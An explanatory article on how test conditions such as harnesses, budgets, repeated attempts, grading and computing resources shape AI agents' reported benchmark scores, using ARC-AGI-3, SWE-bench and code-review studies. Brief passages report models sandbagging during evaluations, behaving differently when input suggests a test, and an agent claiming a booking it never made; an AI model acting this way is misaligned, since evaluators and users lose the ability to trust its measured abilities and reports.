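# How test settings and commercial incentives shape the reported performance of AI agents

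## What is the difference between an optimised and a realistic test of an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a terminal, to finish a task. Companies now offer agents for programming, research, customer support and general office work. Much of what the public knows about their abilities comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed grading method, so that evaluators can give different systems the same test. An agent's score depends on both the model and the test conditions, including the software around the model, its budget, the choice of tasks, the grading, and the people whose work serves as the comparison.

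An optimised test uses conditions that someone chose or tuned so that the agent does as well as it can. A realistic test matches the conditions in which people would use the agent for work. An optimised test is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether an agent can do a task at all, but an office manager deciding whether to buy the agent needs a realistic one. A result from one kind of test is misleading when people quote it as if it came from the other.

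### One office task, from instruction to score

A clerk at an invented furniture firm wants to know which customers have not paid. A folder holds 40 invoices from March, and a spreadsheet holds the bank statement. The clerk asks the agent to list the March invoices that are still unpaid and give the total owed. The right answer is six invoices totalling £18,240.

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to a harness, which many authors call a "scaffold". This is the software that feeds the model information, runs its tools and manages its memory during a task. The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to open the folder, and the harness opens it and returns the file names. The model then requests the first invoice, and the exchange continues for perhaps sixty steps, until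 the model writes a file with its list and stops.

A grader, here a short program, compares that file with an answer key. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, the state of things afterwards. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, so the grader checks the file and ignores the agent's closing message. Because output varies between runs, the evaluators repeat the task and call each run a trial. Three passes in four trials give a pass rate of 75%. The benchmark score is the average of this pass rate and the pass rates on two hundred other office tasks.

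The evaluators may not accept the first score they get. Suppose they notice that the agent adds up the totals before tax, or that it runs out of budget at invoice 31. They reword the instruction, add a spreadsheet tool and raise the limit. Adjusting prompts, tools and budget to bring out what a model can do is called elicitation. It is ordinary good practice, but *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns against tuning on the same tasks that produce the reported score. It suggests starting with a three-way split: two to five tasks for free experiment, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the tuning is over. The guide mainly concerns simpler tests of models, though much of its advice carries over to agents.

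Held-out tasks are tasks that evaluators keep from developers and agents until the scored run. They protect against contamination, which means access to the test answers or to near copies of the tasks. Contamination can happen in training, if the answer key was on the web when the developer collected its data, or during the test, if the agent finds the key with a browser. A score of 75% also means little without a human baseline, which evaluators can get by, for example, paying ten bookkeepers to do the same task and measuring their accuracy and time.

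A result is first-party if the system's own developer measures and publishes it, and third-party if any other body does, whoever pays for it.

### The parts of a test setting

Each part of the furniture firm's test could lean towards the optimised or the realistic.

| Part of the setting | Optimised | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Task choice | Clean scans, all in one folder, with one payment per invoice | A fair sample of the firm's months, including duplicates and a customer who paid two bills in one transfer |
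| Instructions | Wording refined over many runs, with the output format spelled out | The two lines a busy clerk would type |
| Tools | Purpose-built tools for reading invoices and matching payments | The firm's own accounting program, with its log-ins and pop-ups |
| Memory | Accurate notes on the file layout, prepared in advance | Whatever the product retains from earlier sessions, stale notes included |
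| Time and money | A budget so large that it never runs out | The cost and delay the firm would tolerate |
| Number of attempts | Several, with the best one counting | One, perhaps with a correction from the clerk |
| Grading | A check of six invoice numbers and a total | The clerk's judgement on whether the list can go to the debt collector |
| Human comparison | Strangers to the firm, working against the clock | The clerk who does the job now, with the usual software |

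Grading and the human comparison change what counts as success rather than how the agent behaves, but they can affect the headline result just as much as settings that change its behaviour.

Agents sometimes do better in realistic conditions than on a benchmark. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that an agent able to do a task may fail a benchmark because it hits a CAPTCHA or a limit on how often it may query a website. A human colleague could clear either obstacle in seconds. Grading can also be faulty. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical work on the command line, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked one particular location. It also describes a flight-booking task that its own model Claude Opus 4.5 failed under the test's rules because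 it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result.

### Four questions behind a score

People test agents to answer at least four different questions:

- What is the best the model can do?
- How do several models compare under equal conditions?
- How does a product usually perform?
- What changes when people use it at work?

An optimised test is suited to finding the most a model can do. A security agency that fears an agent could break into a power grid learns little from watching it fail with a clumsy prompt and a small budget, because an attacker would use a better prompt and a larger budget. Kapoor and colleagues argue that abilities which appear only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread, so a best-case result gives early warning. This is part of their case for open-world evaluations, in which researchers closely follow an agent through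 a few long tasks in real surroundings. They also concede that one success shows a task is feasible but may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

A fair comparison of models can mean giving each one the same settings or putting the same effort into finding good settings for each. A neutral harness is a single minimal harness that evaluators use unchanged for every developer's model, while a provider harness uses the features a developer built for its own model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, considers a standardised harness usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for assessing the frontier of what agents can do. The International Network's guide requires identical grading in every case but lets the choice of prompts depend on the test's purpose, since a prompt that suits a model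 badly reveals little about its ability. A neutral harness gives every model the same settings, but few customers work in those conditions. Such a comparison can be fair without being either optimised or realistic.

The usual performance of a product is a matter of ordinary tasks, first attempts and consistency. Here the way of counting attempts does a lot of work. Suppose an agent passes a given task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. Then:

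- the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which evaluators call pass@k;
- the chance that all *k* tries succeed is *p*^*k*, which they write as pass^k.

At *p* = 75% and *k* = 3, the same agent has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Anthropic recommends the first measure for tools where one success is enough and the second for customer-facing agents, which users expect to work every time. The formulas apply to one task at a time. Across a benchmark, an average of 75% could also come from an agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, so extra attempts would solve no more tasks.

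What changes at work is a question about people. The change in the speed, quantity or quality of work caused by having the AI is its uplift, and a field trial measures an agent's effect on people doing their ordinary jobs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws the contrast with benchmarks sharply: a benchmark grades a model's output against a fixed test, while a randomised trial assigns people by lot to work with or without the AI and then measures the people. The word "uplift" suggests improvement, but the effect can be zero or negative. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, write a related quantity, which they call utility, as a subtraction:

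utility = capability after using the system − capability before

A person's performance can be compared with their ability before any exposure, which shows lasting change, or with their current unaided ability, which shows only how much the help adds at that moment. A clerk could gain on the second measure while slowly losing the skill that the first one tracks.

In the furniture firm example, an optimised score misleads because the pass rate is 75% whether the agent saves the clerk time or not. Say the clerk takes 60 minutes to do the March list by hand. With the agent, the clerk spends 5 minutes on the instruction and then has to check every list, because nothing marks the wrong ones. One list in four fails, and the clerk redoes it from scratch. If checking takes 20 minutes, the average is 5 + 20 + (0.25 × 60) = 40 minutes, a saving of a third. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average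 is 65 minutes, which is longer than doing the list by hand.

An agent would score 99.9% on an optimised test that allowed five attempts and counted the best. That score depends on a grader with an answer key to pick out the good attempt. The clerk has no answer key, and would not need the list if one existed.

### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medicine draws the same distinction between efficacy and effectiveness trials. An efficacy trial tests whether a treatment does more good than harm under optimum conditions, and an effectiveness trial tests the same thing under real-world conditions. According to *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention*, Brian Flay set out the distinction in a 1986 paper on health promotion and credited Cochrane with first making it in 1971. *Tempering implementation optimism* gives the example of a drug that patients first receive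 in hospital, with precise doses and professional oversight, and later in everyday care, where they have other illnesses and only ordinary supervision.

The two kinds of test also use different comparisons. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* retells a case from an early and influential paper by Schwartz and Lellouch. Doctors want to test a cancer drug that patients take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make it work better. The comparison group should also wait 30 days if the doctors want to know whether the drug has any effect, but should start radiotherapy at once, as in normal practice, if they want to know whether to use it. Patients on the drug could do better than the first comparison group but worse than the second, because the delay could harm them more than the drug helps. A realistic test at the furniture firm would likewise compare the agent with whatever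 the clerk would otherwise have done, which might include using a simple spreadsheet formula.

Few trials are entirely optimised or entirely realistic. *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* describes a continuum on which each feature of a trial can be placed separately, and the rows of the table above work the same way. For example, a benchmark can combine real invoices with an unlimited budget. The exercise paper also treats adherence as a key difference, because efficacy concerns the people who follow the programme, while effectiveness concerns everyone who was offered it. The same difference arises when a firm buys two hundred agent licences and finds sixty in use.

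In medicine, efficacy is necessary for effectiveness but does not guarantee it. If an everyday trial finds no benefit and nobody has run an efficacy trial first, researchers cannot tell whether the treatment is useless or people used it badly. This is a good reason to keep optimised tests of agents. However, according to *The Concept of Clinical Economics and its Relation with Effectiveness*, a treatment can also prove more effective in practice than in its efficacy trial, depending on how practical obstacles combine with the individual choices of doctors and patients. An agent may likewise do better in practice than in tests if workers give it mainly the jobs it does well.

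The comparison between clinical trials and agent tests is imperfect. Most benchmarks are closer to laboratory assays than to trials because they involve no users, whereas even an efficacy trial involves patients. The rule that efficacy must come first is also weaker for agents, because an agent that fails a task alone by missing one invoice may still save time for a clerk who notices the omission.

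### Validity and the evaluation gap

A test is valid if its score measures what people say it measures. Researchers distinguish several kinds of validity. Construct validity is how well the test matches the ability it is named for. If a benchmark of "accounting skill" consists of tidy invoices, a high score may show only skill with tidy invoices. External validity is whether the result holds under other conditions, and *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "ecological validity" for whether the test resembles real use. Trials with people also need internal validity, which means good grounds to believe that the AI caused the difference in results. If a firm's keenest clerks adopt the agent first, their better results may be due to the clerks rather than the agent.

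Kapoor and colleagues see a structural difficulty with construct validity, because any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to train on. Scores can therefore rise without an improvement in the broader ability the test was meant to track. According to the International Network's guide, external validity is also at risk because a model may behave differently when cues in its input suggest a test.

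The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap": a system's scores in tests before release are an unreliable guide to how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the report with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They attribute the gap to three limitations. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the answer by a shortcut. Second, good benchmark performance does not reliably predict behaviour in use. Third, no test before release can anticipate every way a system might fail. They add that most developers neither track nor disclose contamination.

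In one cited study, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, which shows that a benchmark can miss a change that users would notice. The study tested chat models rather than agents, so it is better evidence for that general point than for how large the gap is for office work.

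Bengio and colleagues report that tests in controlled settings often overestimate practical usefulness, though in some experiments models performed below their ability during evaluations, a pattern known as sandbagging. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, and agents have become far more capable since, so any particular failure they list may no longer occur. But higher scores alone do not show how well those scores predict performance in use. Mondal and Bhardwaj examined 28 deployments across education, healthcare, software engineering and law. One, which predates today's agents, was a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis that did well in internal validation and then missed 67% of cases. Such cases show that good test results can fail to carry over in several fields, sometimes by a large margin, but not how often this happens.

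## How far can test settings alone move an agent's score?

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes AI benchmarks, ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra through the same set of puzzle games in two harnesses. It scored 62.7% in a neutral harness and 99.9% in a provider harness, an unusually large difference for one setting. In other experiments, changing the amount of computer memory available to an agent moved its score by up to 6 points, and rerunning an unchanged test typically moved it by a point or two.

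### The games in ARC-AGI-3

The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules, including what counts as winning. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell, and the game returns the updated grid. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that works as a tutorial.

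*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning something new. The benchmark therefore scores an agent on how many actions it needs compared with people new to the same game. Only actions that affect the game count, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower an agent's score. The best models scored below 1% in March 2026.

Scores on these games are sensitive to the harness because the games reward learning over many turns. Suppose a player discovers on turn 12 that touching a blue block opens a door, and needs that fact again on turn 80. A language model keeps nothing between requests and works only from the text the harness sends it, so if the harness has dropped that fact by turn 80, the model has to rediscover it.

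### Retained reasoning and compaction

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, although it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

Before each action, Sol reasons privately at length, interpreting the picture, guessing at the rules and making a plan. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. On the next turn, Sol still received a record of its moves and some brief notes, but without the reasoning behind them it had to interpret the game from scratch.

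The harness also used rolling truncation, dropping the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold about 42 pictures. In a longer game the model would lose its early experiments, which often reveal the rules.

OpenAI replaced the two features with retained reasoning and compaction. A game then runs as follows:

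1. The harness sends the model the current picture of the grid.
2. The model produces its private reasoning and chooses an action.
3. The harness carries out the action and keeps the reasoning in the conversation, along with the new picture.
4. On the next turn the model receives its earlier reasoning as well as its earlier moves, and continues from there.
5. When the conversation grows too long, a summary replaces the older material, and the game goes on.

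Both settings are general options in OpenAI's current developer interface, and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. Neither contains any information about the games. With both switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's news article *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* soon compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the record holder at the time. The two models had run in different harnesses and played different games. Sol's figure came from the public set, whereas ARC Prize tests models for its leaderboard on a "semi-private" set, which it does not publish but must send to the companies' servers during a test. The reasoning effort differed too. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation had time to test Opus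 5 on these games at only one effort level, which was not the highest.

It is hard to say which model the difference in games favoured. ARC Prize considers the public games harder than the semi-private ones, but Sol did better on the public games when both runs used the official harness.

### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

For Astra's launch, ARC Prize itself ran the model on the semi-private games with both kinds of harness. Its Standard harness is neutral and has a minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness adds retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

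| Reasoning effort | Score, neutral harness | Score, provider harness | Cost, neutral harness | Cost, provider harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

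The headline gap of 37 points is the difference between the best scores in each harness. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to more than 80 at the low setting. Across effort settings, scores span 45 points in the neutral harness but only three in the provider harness. Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in the provider harness than with maximum reasoning in the neutral one. A plausible explanation is that a model needs a lot of reasoning if it has to interpret the game afresh on every turn, but not if it keeps its earlier conclusions.

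The better results also cost less. ARC Prize compared the public and semi-private games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level. The provider harness used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) and took less than a third of the time. Within the provider harness, cost rose steadily as effort fell, probably because a model that plans less makes more moves, and each move requires another request.

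Small differences in the table deserve little weight. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so the 99.9% at high effort may not be a real improvement on the 98.6% at maximum effort. In the neutral harness, the agent scored 18 points higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning. That gap is less likely to be chance, but ARC Prize does not explain it. The current policy also caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000. Every run in the table cost more, and stopping the agent at the cap could have changed the scores.

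Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that an advance draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra 98.6%, while the live version gave 99.99%. Those figures closely match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort, respectively. OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher result, since its launch table reports the best score at any effort level.

### How two tests became one comparison

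The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance". Sol, an older model, ran in the neutral harness, so the gap between the two OpenAI scores combines the difference between the models with the advantage Astra got from a more favourable harness.

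Comparing Sol in the neutral harness with Astra in the provider harness gives an apparent gain of 92 points. With both models in the neutral harness, the gain is 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The other 37 points come from changing the harness. With both in the provider harness, the gain would be about 62 points, but this estimate is rougher because Sol's only published score there, 38.3%, is for the public games. Astra is much better than Sol in either harness, but the mixed comparison exaggerates the improvement.

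The mixed comparison was widely repeated. The technology news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness, and that a follow-up article about human parity had relied on the same figures. Other journalists avoided the mistake. Buntz (2026) led with the neutral figure on launch day, under the headline *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

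ARC Prize has not entirely kept the two tests apart. It promised to label every result with its harness, and its page on Astra does so. But in late November 2026, the overview in ARC Prize's *Results* had a single column for ARC-AGI-3 that did not mention a harness. It listed GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%. GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were all above 97%, while several smaller models released that autumn were below 10%. Readers cannot tell from that list alone how much of the gap between the two groups is due to the models.

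### The case for each harness

OpenAI mainly argues that people do not use its models in a generic harness. ChatGPT and Codex both retain reasoning and compact long conversations, so a test without these features measures a configuration that OpenAI does not offer in its own products. OpenAI adds that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so deleting that reasoning tests them under conditions they were not trained for.

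Using the same harness for every model can therefore handicap some more than others. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older style of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the shared harness unintentionally favoured Anthropic.

ARC Prize argues that when every model has the same minimal interface, differences in scores can be attributed to the models. When each developer chooses its own settings, evaluators are comparing combinations of model and software, and a developer can rise in the rankings by improving the software. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the foundation originally refused special harnesses because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into building a system for the task.

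ARC Prize had good evidence that human effort could largely determine a model's score. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a handcrafted harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. In April 2026, when models without such help were scoring close to zero, ARC Prize deliberately built as much human insight as it could into its own harness. That harness scored 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

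This evidence counts against harnesses built for particular games, but much less against retained reasoning and compaction, which pass on only what the model itself has worked out or seen. They also raised Astra's score on games that ARC Prize does not publish. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made the same distinction in his July reply to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer of the interface. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if providers used different settings, but considered it acceptable as long as they reported the settings and the cost.

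OpenAI has the better argument about what its customers get, and ARC Prize has the better one about comparing models. The neutral harness shows how models compare when each must choose what to write down for later. This is a real ability, which ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should have. The provider harness shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. For people choosing between finished products, the provider harness is closer to what they would buy, although a puzzle game is still very different from their work.

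ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra built map readers, route planners and, in one maze game, separate programs for navigation and combat. The human players who set the baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its software. In a similar case mentioned by TNW, the chip company Nvidia used its own harness to take Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level.

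### Harnesses for office work and programming

Games that depend so heavily on memory may exaggerate the effect of a harness. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured that effect on commercial work instead. They used 94 tasks from seven companies, including screening CVs, writing investment research and choosing the cheapest set of components that meets a specification. They ran six models inside four commercial agent products, in 14 combinations. The table shows average scores out of 100 for the models they tested in more than one product.

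| Model | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4 | 53.5 | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.5 | 47.6 | 54.9 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.8 | not tested | 49.9 | not tested |
| GLM-5 | 48.7 | 49.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 | not tested | not tested |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11 points lower in OpenAI's Codex than in Anthropic's Claude Code, and 24 points lower on the finance tasks alone. GPT-5.2's score varied by 15 points and was highest in GitHub Copilot rather than in OpenAI's own product, so a developer's harness is not always the best one for its model. The other three models' scores hardly changed.

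The harness also changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5.2 by 11 points in Claude Code but lost to it by 5 in GitHub Copilot. Opus 4.6 still came first in every product where the researchers compared it with other models, so a large lead can hold across harnesses even when the lower rankings change.

Lu and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the harness matters as much as the model. Within Codex and within GitHub Copilot, the scores of the models they ran spanned 10 or 11 points, about as much as changing the harness moved Opus 4.6's score. In Claude Code, however, the six models' scores spanned 25 points, more than any change of harness produced.

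The researchers repeated the whole test for only one combination, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, which they ran three times. They report a 95% confidence interval of ±1.8 points, but that figure equals the standard deviation of the runs. A conventional 95% interval would be about ±4.5 points. The 11-point gap is still well outside that range, but many of the smaller gaps between the 14 combinations are not.

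*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports an even larger difference for programming agents. The researchers ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, graded by automated tests. Devstral-2, a model from the French company Mistral, solved 63.5% of the problems in a minimal harness that the researchers had written themselves and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a richer one. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, did slightly better there than in the minimal harness. Scores seem to depend on how well the harness suits the model, and extra features do not guarantee a good fit.

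### The computer behind the agent

The computing resources available to an agent that writes and runs programs are another test setting. Evaluators usually give each task a container, a sealed-off part of a machine with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of its tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

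The benchmark's makers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system and the official leaderboard both followed these recommendations but enforced them differently. Anthropic's system treated the recommended amount as both a guarantee and a hard limit, so it shut a container down as soon as the agent went over, even for a moment. The leaderboard ran on a more lenient service that tolerated brief excesses.

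Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict enforcement of the specification to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. Container errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

Up to about three times the specification, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. The error rate fell to 2.1%, but the change in the success rate was within the noise, because most of the agents that had crashed were unlikely to have reached a correct answer anyway. Above that level, the error rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from crashing had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from agents solving tasks by methods that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages or running test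 suites that need a lot of memory.

One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the standard data science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any code of its own. Other models write the mathematics themselves with basic tools and succeed under a tight or a generous limit. Tight limits therefore favor agents that use few resources, while generous ones favor agents that can make use of more. Neither suits every purpose, but the realistic setting is the machine on which the buyer will run the agent.

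The effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points, a small gain that is expected because these tasks need less memory. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction for several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though it has not measured this. The company recommends scepticism about leaderboard leads of under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

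### Running the same test again

Even with every setting fixed, an agent's score changes from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues designed the programming study mainly to measure this variation. They ran each of their 12 combinations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times on all 500 problems. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The model Qwen3-32B, for example, averaged 23.9% in one harness, but a researcher who tested it once could have reported anything from 21.4% to 26.4%.

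Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model produces text one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice of token is. At temperature zero the model should always take the most probable token and so give identical answers, but in practice its answers still vary because of tiny rounding differences that arise from the hardware and from the way a server groups requests together. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score in the minimal harness from 31.4% to 20.4%.

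Small differences grow because everything an agent does depends on what it has already written. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens and diverged at the 94th. One run searched for a piece of code in a single file, on the assumption that it was the right one, while the other searched a whole directory. The first run then put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the second found the right place and passed.

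An agent's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. On one office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, the same agent scored 0 in one run and 0.679 out of 1 in another, even though the evaluators had reset the software to the same starting state. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of this variation, far more than averaging over a few dozen does.

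The size of the noise determines how many runs a comparison needs. Suppose a benchmark score has a standard deviation of σ points from run to run, and an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points between two agents, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of runs for each agent is then about

n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)².

Bjarnason and colleagues found that the standard deviation (σ) between runs was typically 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a 5-point difference between two agents takes two runs of each, a 2-point difference takes nine and a 1-point difference takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, which is expensive when a single run can cost tens of thousands of dollars, as it can with Astra.

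The three models in the study are weak by current standards, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger ones. If an agent solves nearly every task, its score can't vary much. But small differences have more time to grow in longer tasks, and compaction, which neither harness in the study used, could add more variation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most of the company's current evaluations also have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the harness and the run.

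### Several attempts at each task

Evaluators can also let the agent try each task *k* times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. For independent attempts at a single task, the chance of this, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Using a whole benchmark's score as *p* usually gives a result that is far too high.

OpenAI's launch post for Astra includes an example from SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI, Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. The formula predicts 1 − 0.441⁴, or 96.2%, for four attempts. The table also shows Astra's result and two from the programming study.

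| Agent and benchmark | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 4 | 96.2% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 4 | 99.98% | 99.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 5 | 87.9% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 5 | 99.4% | 76.2% |

The formula uses the agent's average success rate, so it overstates the score from repeated attempts whenever tasks differ in difficulty. Four attempts per task raise an agent's score from 50% to 94% if it has an even chance on every task, but leave it at 50% if it always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half.

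An agent's failures are correlated. When an agent fails a task once, the task is probably hard for that agent, so its next attempt is less likely than average to succeed. With three more attempts, Sol solved about 29% of the tasks it had failed at first, but it would have solved 91% if the attempts were independent. Sol's two scores are consistent with a model that solves 69% of the tasks about four times in five and never solves the rest. Other mixtures would also fit, but all of them include a large share of tasks on which repetition hardly helps.

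The number of attempts is therefore a test setting whose effect nobody can calculate from the headline score. Allowing more attempts added 13 points for Sol and 11 for Astra. In the programming study, the largest gain from going from one attempt to five was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in the richer harness.

Correlation between attempts at the same problem also makes agents more consistent than you would predict from their average success rates. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance on every problem, it would solve only 0.5% of them five times in a row. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it solved 15.5% of them five times in a row. For Devstral-2 in the minimal harness, the same calculation gives 10%, but the measured figure was 49.1%, so that agent reliably solved about half the benchmark.

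## Does a passing benchmark score mean the work is usable?

An agent can pass a test on every attempt, but the person who needs the work may want more than the grader checks. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers of well-known software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's tests. Graders also fail some good work.

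### Code review after the tests

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified is a fault that someone reported in an open-source project and a developer then fixed. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own fix. A program then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, to check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

In a real project, even after a change passes the tests, a maintainer reads it and decides whether to merge it into the official code. METR paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes by AI agents as they would review any other. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and didn't tell the reviewers which changes came from an AI.

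The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had once accepted all of them. Much of this seems to be a matter of individual judgement about finishing touches, since the reviewers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore reports an agent's result as a share of the human one:

adjusted acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate ÷ 68%

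If maintainers accept an agent's solutions to 34% of the problems, and accept 68% of the human solutions that were good enough to merge, the agent's adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. This means they accept the agent's work half as often as the human work. The test scores need no adjustment because the human changes pass all the tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

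The adjustment is based on only 47 human changes, so the true human rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. That would put the adjusted figure, now 50%, between 42% and 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is too large for any plausible correction to eliminate.

Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported fault, even though they passed every test. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more work accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to style alone.

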